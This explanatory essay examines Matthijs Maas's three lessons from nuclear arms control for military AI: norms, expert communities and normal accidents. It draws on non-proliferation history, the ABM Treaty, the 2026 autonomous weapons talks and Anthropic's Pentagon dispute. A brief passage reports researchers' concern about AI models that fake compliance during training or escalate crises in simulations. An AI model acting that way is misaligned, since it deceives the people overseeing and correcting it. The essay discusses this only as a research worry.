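# Matthijs Maas's three lessons from nuclear arms control for military AI

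## What does Maas argue about arms control for military AI?

Arms control covers the agreements and shared restraints by which states limit the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence*, published in *Contemporary Security Policy*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2019) draws on the history of nuclear arms control to ask whether states could limit military AI in similar ways. He argues that norms can slow the spread of weapons once states build those norms into institutions, that organized groups of experts can get arms control started, and that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that human control does not reliably prevent.

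Maas was at the time a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen and a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He finished his thesis in 2021 and expanded it into a book of more than 600 pages, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). In a review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) noted that the book again compares military AI with past efforts at arms control and again gives expert communities a role in shaping norms.

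### The terms of the question

Military AI is AI used by armed forces, including for logistics, intelligence analysis, target selection and weapons. One kind is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most of the diplomacy has concerned these weapons, but Maas asked about military AI in general, so his argument is also relevant to software that only advises a commander.

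Weapons can proliferate horizontally or vertically. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon to states that did not have it, as when North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of arsenals in states that already have the weapon, as when the United States went from a handful of atomic bombs in 1945 to more than 30,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1960s.

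Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visit nuclear plants and account for the material in them. Many arms control agreements have no such checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide. Some give an independent body rights of access. Others rely on unchecked reports that states write about themselves, or on consultation alone, and nearly 40 percent have no oversight at all. The count does not measure how well the agreements without oversight worked. Still, states might agree to limits on AI even if they could not verify them.

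Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), cites Maas's article among those that find AI hard to verify and among those that look to norms, transparency and expert communities where formal verification proves intractable. Maas seems to hold roughly this position, which may be why two of his three lessons concern norms and experts and none concerns inspection.

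### The debate he entered

Diplomats had been discussing limits on AI weapons for several years when Maas published. In 2013 a UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons. The following year, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the topic. The treaty restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman attributes the halting progress mainly to disagreement among states about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and what counts as "meaningful human control". The latter is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, and power over, a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it. He adds that the states most able to deploy such weapons tended to be the least willing to accept even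 non-binding commitments.

Researchers and engineers outside government have opposed some military uses of AI. In 2015, AI and robotics specialists published an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and warned of an arms race. In 2017, founders of robotics and AI companies sent another letter to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2018, Google employees wrote to their chief executive to protest the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

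Politicians and newspapers spoke of an AI arms race. In September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Eoin McNamara (2024) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that such talk intensifies the competition, because leaders who believe that countries that fall behind lose standing have a reason to hurry and to be careless about safety.

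Maas is cautious about the term "arms race." In his abstract, he puts "arms races" in quotation marks and describes them as something many observers anticipate, and Hatz cites him for the view that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. The reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) says AI resembles computers or the internal combustion engine more than missiles or aircraft. States may race to build tanks, but that would not make all competition over engines an arms race. Maas accordingly allows that the wider competition may include an arms race in military applications, and he wants to control those applications. If he had called the whole competition an arms race, he would have had to defend arms control for a technology that is also used in hospitals and translation services.

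Maas lists several kinds of worry about military AI. Some applications raise ethical and legal objections, others threaten strategic stability (the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first), and others may go wrong. He asks about arms control efforts to "prevent, channel, or contain" the militarization of AI, so a total ban is only one of the outcomes that would count as success.

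### From two lessons to three

Maas developed the argument gradually. In his acknowledgements he thanks the participants of a 2016 Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk. He wrote an intermediate version, *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (Maas, 2018), for a conference on robots and philosophy in Vienna in February 2018. In it he picked out two assumptions that he found implicit in many debates about military AI: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for governance that conflict with their perceived interests.

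Together the two assumptions make arms control look pointless, because no treaty will stop states that must race, and nobody will persuade states that listen only to their interests to try. Maas answered both from nuclear history. In response to the first, he argued that horizontal proliferation and arms races may be "slowed, channeled or even averted". In response to the second, he argued that small communities of experts, appropriately mobilized, can catalyze arms control and curb vertical proliferation. In Vienna, he therefore used the first lesson to explain why more states did not get the bomb, and the second to explain how the states that had it came to accept limits.

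Earlier the same month, in New Orleans, he had presented a separate paper, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018). He began by dividing the problems of AI governance into two groups, "(ab)use" and "accident". The New Orleans paper is about accidents, in which systems fail although nobody wants them to, while the Vienna paper is about use, specifically which states acquire military AI and what might hold them back. In the New Orleans paper, Maas applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the normal accident to both civilian and military AI. Such an accident arises from a system's complexity and tight coupling, and so cannot be fully designed out.

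The 2019 article joins the two lines of work and makes the Vienna lessons more precise. Maas had said in 2018 that proliferation can be slowed, and in 2019 he attributed the slowing to "norm institutionalization", the process by which a shared expectation about proper conduct is written into treaties, organizations and domestic practice. He also now called the mobilized experts "epistemic communities", a political science term for networks of recognized experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims, and who advise governments.

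### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument about norms runs roughly like this:

1. States expected a great military advantage from nuclear weapons, as many now do from AI.
2. Nuclear weapons nevertheless spread less than an inevitable race would have led one to expect.
3. Norms built into institutions, such as the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, helped to slow the spread.
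4. Therefore the spread of military AI is not inevitable either, and norms built into institutions can help to slow it.

To call an arms race inevitable is to claim that no technology of this kind escapes one, so a single good counterexample is enough to refute it. But Maas's counterexample is nuclear weapons, and it applies to AI only if the similarity stated at the start holds. A critic can accept the nuclear history and still reject the conclusion, for instance because uranium is scarce and hard to process while software is easy to copy. Even if norms can slow the proliferation of military AI, they may still fail to do so.

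Maas makes a similar argument about experts. Governments were open to arms control even when their security seemed to depend on nuclear weapons, and organized experts helped to persuade them, so organized experts may do the same for military AI. The word "perceived" matters in the assumption that Maas attacks, because his argument doesn't require states to act against their interests. Experts only need to change what governments believe their interests are, for example by convincing both sides that a new weapon will make each of them less safe. Experts who "catalyze" arms control, in Maas's term, still need governments to have some reason of their own to agree. Maas presents expert communities as one route to restraint, without showing that restraint requires them or that they usually succeed.

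With accidents the reasoning changes character. Its premises come from the New Orleans paper:

1. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later fail in ways that nobody foresaw, and designers cannot remove the risk without giving up much of what makes the systems useful.
2. Many AI systems are opaque to their operators and act very fast.
3. War takes away two things that soften the danger elsewhere, namely time to notice an error and an interest in safety that everyone shares.
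4. A human supervisor may be too slow to step in, or may approve what the machine proposes out of habit.
5. Therefore many military AI systems will remain prone to normal accidents, and assurances of meaningful human control are largely inadequate.

Maas's lesson about accidents is a forecast. He treats nuclear diplomacy as a partial success that others might repeat when he discusses norms and experts, but here he uses the false alarms and near-disasters in the operation of nuclear arsenals as a warning. He limits the forecast with the words "many" and "largely". The argument hardly applies to a program that schedules truck repairs, because its users have time to catch a mistake. Maas holds that human control is a weaker safeguard than it looks, though he does not call it worthless.

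### What the accident argument does to the other two

The accident argument gives states a reason to want arms control in the first place. If accidents are inherent in the technology, even a state that trusts its own officers and obeys the law has reason to fear both its own systems and its rival's. Without this argument, someone who thought that military AI was safe in responsible hands might see no use for norms and experts as means of arms control. Maas warned in 2018 that unexpected interactions between competing systems could cause an escalation that neither side intended, a "flash war". Such a shared danger gives rivals some common ground for a bargain.

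If Maas is right, a promise of meaningful human control may leave most of the accident risk in place. The idea has been central to the CCW talks and seems a natural compromise, since states would keep their AI-enabled weapons and promise that a person will supervise them. But an officer who has a few seconds to confirm a target, based on data the officer hasn't seen, would comply with many possible versions of the rule and prevent few errors. In New Orleans, Maas instead proposed changes to the system and its setting, including looser coupling, less opacity, and limits on a system's autonomy or speed when it operates outside its intended environment. States could in principle write such limits into an agreement, though other parties might find a cap on speed as hard to verify as anything else in software.

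There is some tension here with the lesson about norms, because institutions make a norm durable whether or not it is a good one. If states wrote human control into a treaty as the test of an acceptable weapon, the norm might slow the spread of fully autonomous weapon systems but also make supervised systems that are still prone to accidents seem more acceptable. The case for institutions therefore depends on which norm they uphold, and the accident argument matters more to that choice than the history of non-proliferation.

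None of the three claims implies another, and readers have taken them up separately. McNamara, for example, cites Maas for norm institutionalization and epistemic communities. One could also accept the forecast about accidents and still think arms control is hopeless, believing that states will knowingly field dangerous systems.

Maas concludes that AI differs from the nuclear case in key ways, but that understanding the lessons "remains essential" for anyone who wants to pursue or study the next chapter of arms control. Although the article's title is a question about how viable arms control is, he gives no odds and proposes no treaty in his summary of the argument. He rejects the view that arms control for military AI is hopeless, but he warns those who attempt it against relying on human control.

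## Did norms hold back nuclear weapons, and are they holding back military AI?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas's first lesson depends on why the number stayed so low, and states may have held back for reasons that had little to do with norms.

### The forecast and the outcome

Kennedy drew on a secret memorandum that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. Its estimates, reproduced in Lavoy (2004), *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, were more modest than Kennedy's warning. McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many more to follow soon after, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was.

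By the end of 1973, two of the eight, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa built six weapons before it ended its program in 1989 and dismantled them. Half the countries on the list therefore built nuclear weapons at some point, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on it.

McNamara also estimated how soon various countries could carry out a first test and how much they wanted to:

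| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | built no weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | built weapons without declaring them |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | ended its program |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | built no weapon |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | built no weapon |
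| Italy | 5–6 | low | built no weapon |

The outcomes match the estimates of motivation better than those of ability. Canada was closer to a test than any country but China, and it never built a weapon. *Not that bad* (van der Meer, 2011) argues that many Cold War forecasts went wrong because they did not separate the capacity to build a bomb from the desire for one. This weakens Maas's lesson somewhat. If Canada and Italy hardly wanted the bomb in 1963, no treaty was needed to stop them, and the gap between 25 and nine overstates how much restraint needs explaining.

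States that took steps toward nuclear weapons and then stopped are better evidence. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, reviews work by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, who counted 36 states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activities since 1945. Nine of them are armed today, which leaves 27. Some of those may not have stopped for good, but Potter writes that the overwhelming majority of states with nuclear ambitions gave them up well before they had a weapon. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored the option and ten that acquired weapons, including South Africa. The totals differ partly because governments hide these programs and scholars disagree about what to include. On either count, about seven in ten of these states have no nuclear weapons today.

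Müller and Schmidt also found that the share of the world's states with nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960, which they attribute partly to a change in norms. They emphasize a 1961 UN resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that states that became independent after the resolution saw being non-nuclear as the mark of a good citizen. But dozens of poor countries became independent in those years, and few could have built a bomb, so they would have lowered the share even without a norm. The older states are better evidence for the norm's effect, because several of them began to shut down existing programs in the same period, though Müller and Schmidt think the norm affected these states less.

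### Three models and the case of Ukraine

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan offered three explanations of such decisions. In his security model, states build the bomb to protect themselves against foreign threats, especially nuclear ones. In his domestic politics model, the bomb serves the narrower interests of particular officials, officers or politicians, and a program may end when they lose influence. In his norms model, weapons symbolize what a modern and respectable state is. A government may therefore want the bomb when great powers are admired for having it, and give it up when respectable states are expected to do without it.

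Ukraine is a hard case for the security model. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory and bordered Russia, a much larger nuclear-armed state. By the end of May 1996, it had sent the last of its warheads to Russia. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Sagan thought security could not explain why states in dangerous regions, such as Ukraine and Egypt, gave up on nuclear weapons. A defender of the model can answer that Moscow controlled the launch codes, so the warheads offered Ukraine little immediate protection, and that the United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine security assurances in 1994.

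The domestic explanation explains Ukraine's disarmament better. Potter found that the main players in Kyiv feared economic collapse and separatism in Crimea more than a foreign attack, and nuclear weapons were no help with either. They also understood that access to foreign capital and technology depended on disarmament. Sagan gave most weight to norms, in particular to the NPT and to Ukraine's wish to be seen as a good international citizen that could join Western institutions. France joined a small club of great powers when it tested its first bomb in 1960, whereas Ukraine would have been outside a treaty that nearly every state had joined if it had kept its warheads in the 1990s.

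Potter judged that the NPT was only a secondary factor in Ukraine's decision to disarm. Farago, in a 2025 reply to Sagan, goes further and argues that neither domestic politics nor norms can replace security as an explanation, in Ukraine or in Sagan's other cases. But the motives are hard to separate. Western governments tied money to disarmament partly to uphold the treaty, so a Ukrainian official who cared only about the economy was still responding indirectly to the norm. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and full invasion in 2022 have given other governments a reason to doubt that nuclear restraint is safe.

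### Does the treaty deserve the credit?

NPT members have pursued nuclear weapons less often than other states, but they may have joined because they had no such plans. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, in work that Potter discusses, found that states joined sooner if they faced little threat or would have struggled to build a bomb. Etel Solingen found that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had mostly decided against the bomb before they ratified the treaty. Simply comparing members with non-members will therefore overstate the treaty's effect.

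Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. The think tank CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation. They used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and other variables. The idea is that countries that seemed equally inclined to join should also have had a similar interest in nuclear weapons, so any remaining difference in behavior is more plausibly due to the treaty. They put the probability that a state pursued nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

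The matching is limited by what researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants a bomb will hide the evidence, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot account for every relevant variable, but their test indicated that an unmeasured influence would have to be very strong to reverse their finding. Earlier statistical work was less favorable to the treaty. Of 13 studies, six associated it with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 result the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because treaty membership was not assigned at random.

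Still, a treaty may bind even a state that had no interest in a bomb when it joined. If a later government wanted one, it would have to expel inspectors to pursue it openly, which would reveal its plans to powerful states that might impose sanctions or attack. One would expect an institution to add this constraint to a shared opinion, since the commitment outlasts the people who made it.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the NPT. But CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced them while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. In an earlier analysis that Potter cites, Bleek similarly found that signing the treaty did not make states less likely to start a weapons program but did make them less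 likely to finish one. This seems to be due more to inspectors and outside pressure than to a change in what states considered proper. If so, the nuclear record is weaker evidence about norms without inspection, and a norm on AI may well have to work without it.

### What the other explanations leave for norms

Alliances are the usual explanation for why Japan, South Korea and much of NATO have not built nuclear weapons, since a state under American protection has less need for its own. Solingen disputes this even for Japan, where interest in nuclear weapons did not rise and fall with how reliable the American guarantee seemed. She adds that superpower commitments did not lead North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce the bomb, and that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa renounced it without any guarantee. Potter does not find her evidence conclusive.

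Pressure from the superpowers also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials considered strikes on China's nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union rejected a proposal for joint strikes. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused. A civilian nuclear program could also make a state more vulnerable to pressure. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that such programs increase a state's technical capacity to build a bomb, but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

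Cost and scarce material held other states back. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include most countries with advanced nuclear industries, restricts sales to states it suspects of wanting weapons. Van der Meer considers these limits quite effective, but he concedes that economic and technological barriers make it hard to say how much of the slow spread is due to non-proliferation efforts.

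These other causes leave little restraint that norms alone could explain. Lawrence Scheinman concluded in 1990 that in virtually every case something other than the NPT could account for a state's decision. The case studies in a later 13-country project, which Potter helped lead, gave little support to norms as a separate cause. But norms can work through the other causes. Suppliers need a rule about whom to refuse, and sanctions get more support when their target has broken a promise. Within a government, the treaty gives opponents of the bomb an argument and sometimes an office and a budget. Potter reports that it strengthened these opponents in Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine.

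Maas's claim that institutionalized norms can slow proliferation has fair support if it means that norms helped other forces to do so. There is hardly any support for the idea that norms could have done it without the great powers. Herrera and Credi (2025) recount in *Nuclear Weapons 2* that Ireland's first draft resolution, in 1958, found so little support that Ireland withdrew it. The 1961 version passed, but the treaty came only after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a text and submitted it jointly in March 1968. The treaty let them keep their arsenals in return for a vague duty to negotiate disarmament. American intelligence analysts later judged that the regime had become a strong force against proliferation, and Lavoy attributes this especially to the superpowers' joint leadership.

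The bargain behind the NPT has weakened. The treaty's review conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed outcome. *No outcome no excuse* (2026), from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, argues that states without nuclear weapons now see others expand their arsenals and conclude that such weapons bring power and safety. The limits on the largest arsenals also ended in February 2026, when New START expired. It had capped the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. Trump said he wanted a broader arrangement that included China. An institution can slow proliferation for decades, but it still depends on governments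 that may lose interest in it.

### The norm on autonomous weapons in 2026

The CCW's expert group had worked since 2023 on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, with instructions to proceed by consensus and not to prejudge whether the instrument would be binding. On 4 September 2026 it agreed on a set of elements. In October, 163 states voted for a non-binding resolution on the subject in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. Support was broad but had not grown since 2023, when 164 states voted for the committee's first such resolution.

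The CCW's 128 parties then met in Geneva for a review conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November. They adopted a two-year mandate to begin drafting an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots saw it as the lowest common denominator.

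Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order. The United States was among the countries that opposed such negotiations. It voted for the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons in 2023 but against the one in 2025. Russia has voted against these resolutions from the start. It says that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that the discussion belongs in the CCW, where Russia can block any decision.

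The consensus rule also means that neither Washington nor Moscow blocked the September elements or the November mandate. Both have accepted that there should be a common text. This is some progress, but agreeing commits them to little if the text turns out to be voluntary. A separate problem is that states could agree on the wording but disagree about what it requires of human operators.

Even a binding instrument on autonomous weapons might not provide for inspections, since many arms control agreements don't. Wan and colleagues counted 17 agreements with independent verification that states concluded in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Their count is rough because it came from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University, but it suggests that inspection has become less common. A treaty on autonomous weapons without inspection would lack the part of the NPT that seems to have done most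 to stop programs from reaching a bomb.

### A treaty without the great powers

States that want a ban could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as others did with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2007, after years of deadlock in the CCW, a group of governments began the Oslo Process. They committed to a common goal before negotiating and set a two-year deadline. They also allowed votes, so that no single state had a veto, and included civil society groups. The convention opened for signature in 2008, and more than 100 states have joined. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons.

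The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. Both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war, and in 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has still done real damage to users' reputations, though they don't measure it. The treaty may also have had some effect outside its member states. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster munitions in 2016 and partly blamed a political climate that made foreign sales hard to approve. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shrink the market and slow horizontal proliferation, even if it didn't restrain the largest programs.

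A ban on autonomous weapons would be much weaker than the NPT. The NPT required most states to forgo a weapon they did not have, and the two superpowers enforced it because it suited them. A ban on autonomous weapons would require the leading military powers to give up systems they are building, and its firmest supporters would be states with less to lose. Way and Sasikumar found the same pattern among the early members of the NPT, so a long list of supporters is poor evidence of restraint.

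The norm on autonomous weapons is being institutionalized, but so far without the states that matter most. In some respects it is further along than the nuclear norm was in 1961, when there was a resolution but no draft treaty. Producing one took another seven years and a change of interest in Washington and Moscow, so the absence of a binding agreement in 2026 doesn't show that there will never be one. But the resolutions and mandates have not obliged any state to give up an autonomous weapon it wanted, and there is little reason to think they are holding back military AI.

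## Can experts bring about arms control, and can human control prevent accidents?

Maas's second lesson is that organized experts can catalyze arms control. Part of his evidence is the history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, when both were building missile defenses. The treaty bound each country to defend no more than two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

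### How strategists turned against missile defense

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert influence, Haas (1992) argued that members of an epistemic community must share values that give them a reason to act, as well as beliefs about causes, evidence and policy. They must also have an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their field. They gain influence when governments are unsure what their choices will lead to and ask for advice. If members then take posts in ministries and agencies, their views can outlast the uncertainty. Haas added that the distribution of power among states still limits the influence of such advice.

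Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied this idea to the ABM Treaty. The story begins in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter's studies there showed that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to explain why this was dangerous for both sides. If each fears the other will strike first, each has a reason to strike before that happens, even though neither wants a war. A state is therefore safer when its enemy's retaliatory forces are safe too.

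The same reasoning made missile defense look dangerous. A state that could shoot down a weakened retaliation might be tempted to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to ensure some got through. Scientists also came to doubt missile defense on engineering grounds. Jerome Wiesner, staff director of a 1957 government study of nuclear defense, became convinced that no defense could really protect the American people in a nuclear war.

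These people then moved into government. Wiesner joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee and later became Kennedy's science adviser. They also talked to Soviet counterparts, notably at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. Persuading them was slow. At technical talks in Geneva in 1958, Western experts expected logical argument to win over the Soviet side, but were disappointed. In 1967, President Johnson and Robert McNamara pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defenses. He objected that defense was moral, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

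Adler describes this as a kind of evolution in which experts produced a new idea, the American government selected it as its basis for negotiation, and the treaty preserved it. He also found that the expert community consisted of several factions united against shared rivals, who included strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. Some scientists who wanted full disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure.

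### Did the idea matter, or only the interests?

Leaders may have adopted the experts' idea because it suited them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage. President Nixon had good reasons to bargain that were unrelated to Schelling's ideas. Residents were protesting against interceptor sites near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system. Nixon could trade a defense that Congress might not fund for limits on Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union could avoid a race against a richer rival with better electronics.

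Haas's contributors tried to separate the influence of experts from that of interests by comparing the same officials before and after experts became active, and countries that had such experts with countries that did not. The second comparison is of little use for a treaty with two parties. The first depends on when Soviet officials changed their minds. If they were already telling each other in private that missile defenses were destabilizing before the United States decided to build any, the expert explanation is stronger. If they changed their minds only afterwards, interests are probably the better explanation. The public record seems to favor interests, because Moscow announced that it was ready to discuss missile defenses in June 1968, days after the Senate voted to fund an American system.

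The content of the treaty is harder to explain by interests alone. A wish to save money or avoid a losing race could have led to many different bargains, and it's odd that two military powers chose to restrict the weapons that most people regarded as harmless. Experts probably made this particular bargain available, and interests led leaders to take it when they did, which fits the word "catalyze". But experts could not preserve the treaty once interests changed. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted defenses against smaller states.

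One success is weak evidence for a general lesson. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities focuses on scientists and on single cases. Failures are also easy to find. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines the scientists and strategists behind American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, and many of the programs they supported eventually faltered.

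### Are AI experts such a community?

The founders of robotics and AI companies who wrote to the CCW in 2017 had clear technical credibility, and they offered to advise the diplomats. They warned of a third revolution in warfare and asked governments to find a way to prevent it. But they didn't propose a rule or explain how to check compliance with one.

A year later, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against Project Maven and stating that Google should not be "in the business of war". Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise. The protest shows that engineers with scarce skills have leverage over a firm, at least for a while. It is a poor example of expert advice in Haas's sense, because the signatories' main claim was moral and they addressed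 their employer rather than a government.

The closest match is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper by Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. They start from verification. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable test can show whether an AI model will make decisions that escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop such tools, and they suggest monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. They concede that nobody has yet shown that computing power tracks military risk closely enough for this to work.

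They cite both Haas and Adler and call for experts on AI, military strategy and diplomacy to work together. This proposal to form a community suggests that one doesn't yet exist on the scale that the nuclear case would require.

AI experts also don't agree on what the problem is. The founders feared autonomous weapons, the Google staff feared complicity, and Fujimoto and Benz worry about models that escalate in simulated crises, models that fake compliance during training, and commanders who gradually lose control. Adler's factions also disagreed about a lot, but they agreed that vulnerable forces invite attack, and could base a treaty on that claim. Maas's argument about accidents might provide a similar basis for AI arms control if rival militaries came to believe it.

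Access is less of a problem in Washington, where AI companies and government laboratories already work with the armed forces. But the experts Adler describes also had regular contact with Soviet scientists, and open letters and advice to one government cannot replace that contact.

The experts' independence is harder to judge. The nuclear strategists were not fully independent, since the Air Force paid for much of RAND's work, but many leading AI researchers work for companies that sell the systems in question. Haas offers some reason not to dismiss them for this. In the ozone negotiations, a company's own atmospheric scientists stood by their findings even though these hurt its immediate business.

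### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, tried to set its own limits on military use of its model, Claude. It sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

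The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is an awkward precedent for companies that want to build restraints into military AI, because their power to enforce those restraints becomes a reason to exclude them as suppliers. In August, however, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

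Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public and forced the government to defend its position in court, but it did not produce a limit on autonomous weapons. A company can withhold its product, but a government with other suppliers can replace it. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have bound China or Russia, so experts who want arms control still have to persuade governments.

### Perrow's two conditions

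Charles Perrow developed the idea of the normal accident after the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island. He thought such accidents were likely in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A university meets only the first condition, since a mistake in one department rarely brings down the rest. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly easy to follow.

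On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. In an unplanned interaction, mechanical forces from the breakup released the bombs and triggered steps in the arming sequence that should have followed only a deliberate drop. The system was also tightly coupled, because one bomb went through most of the sequence while the crew were trying to escape, and nobody could interrupt it. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He was alarmed because a short circuit might have bypassed it.

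The Patriot, an automated American air defense system, killed three British and American airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A British inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery received no valid signal identifying the jet as friendly, probably because equipment on the aircraft had failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

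### Sagan's contest and the clean record

A critic could reply that the Patriot had ordinary faults that better training and firing rules might fix. This is roughly the position of high reliability theory, which grew out of studies of organizations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Its supporters hold that hazardous systems can be extremely safe if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly, let people on the spot make decisions, and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theorists answer that safety competes with other goals, that backups add complexity, and that organizations hide the errors they most need to learn from.

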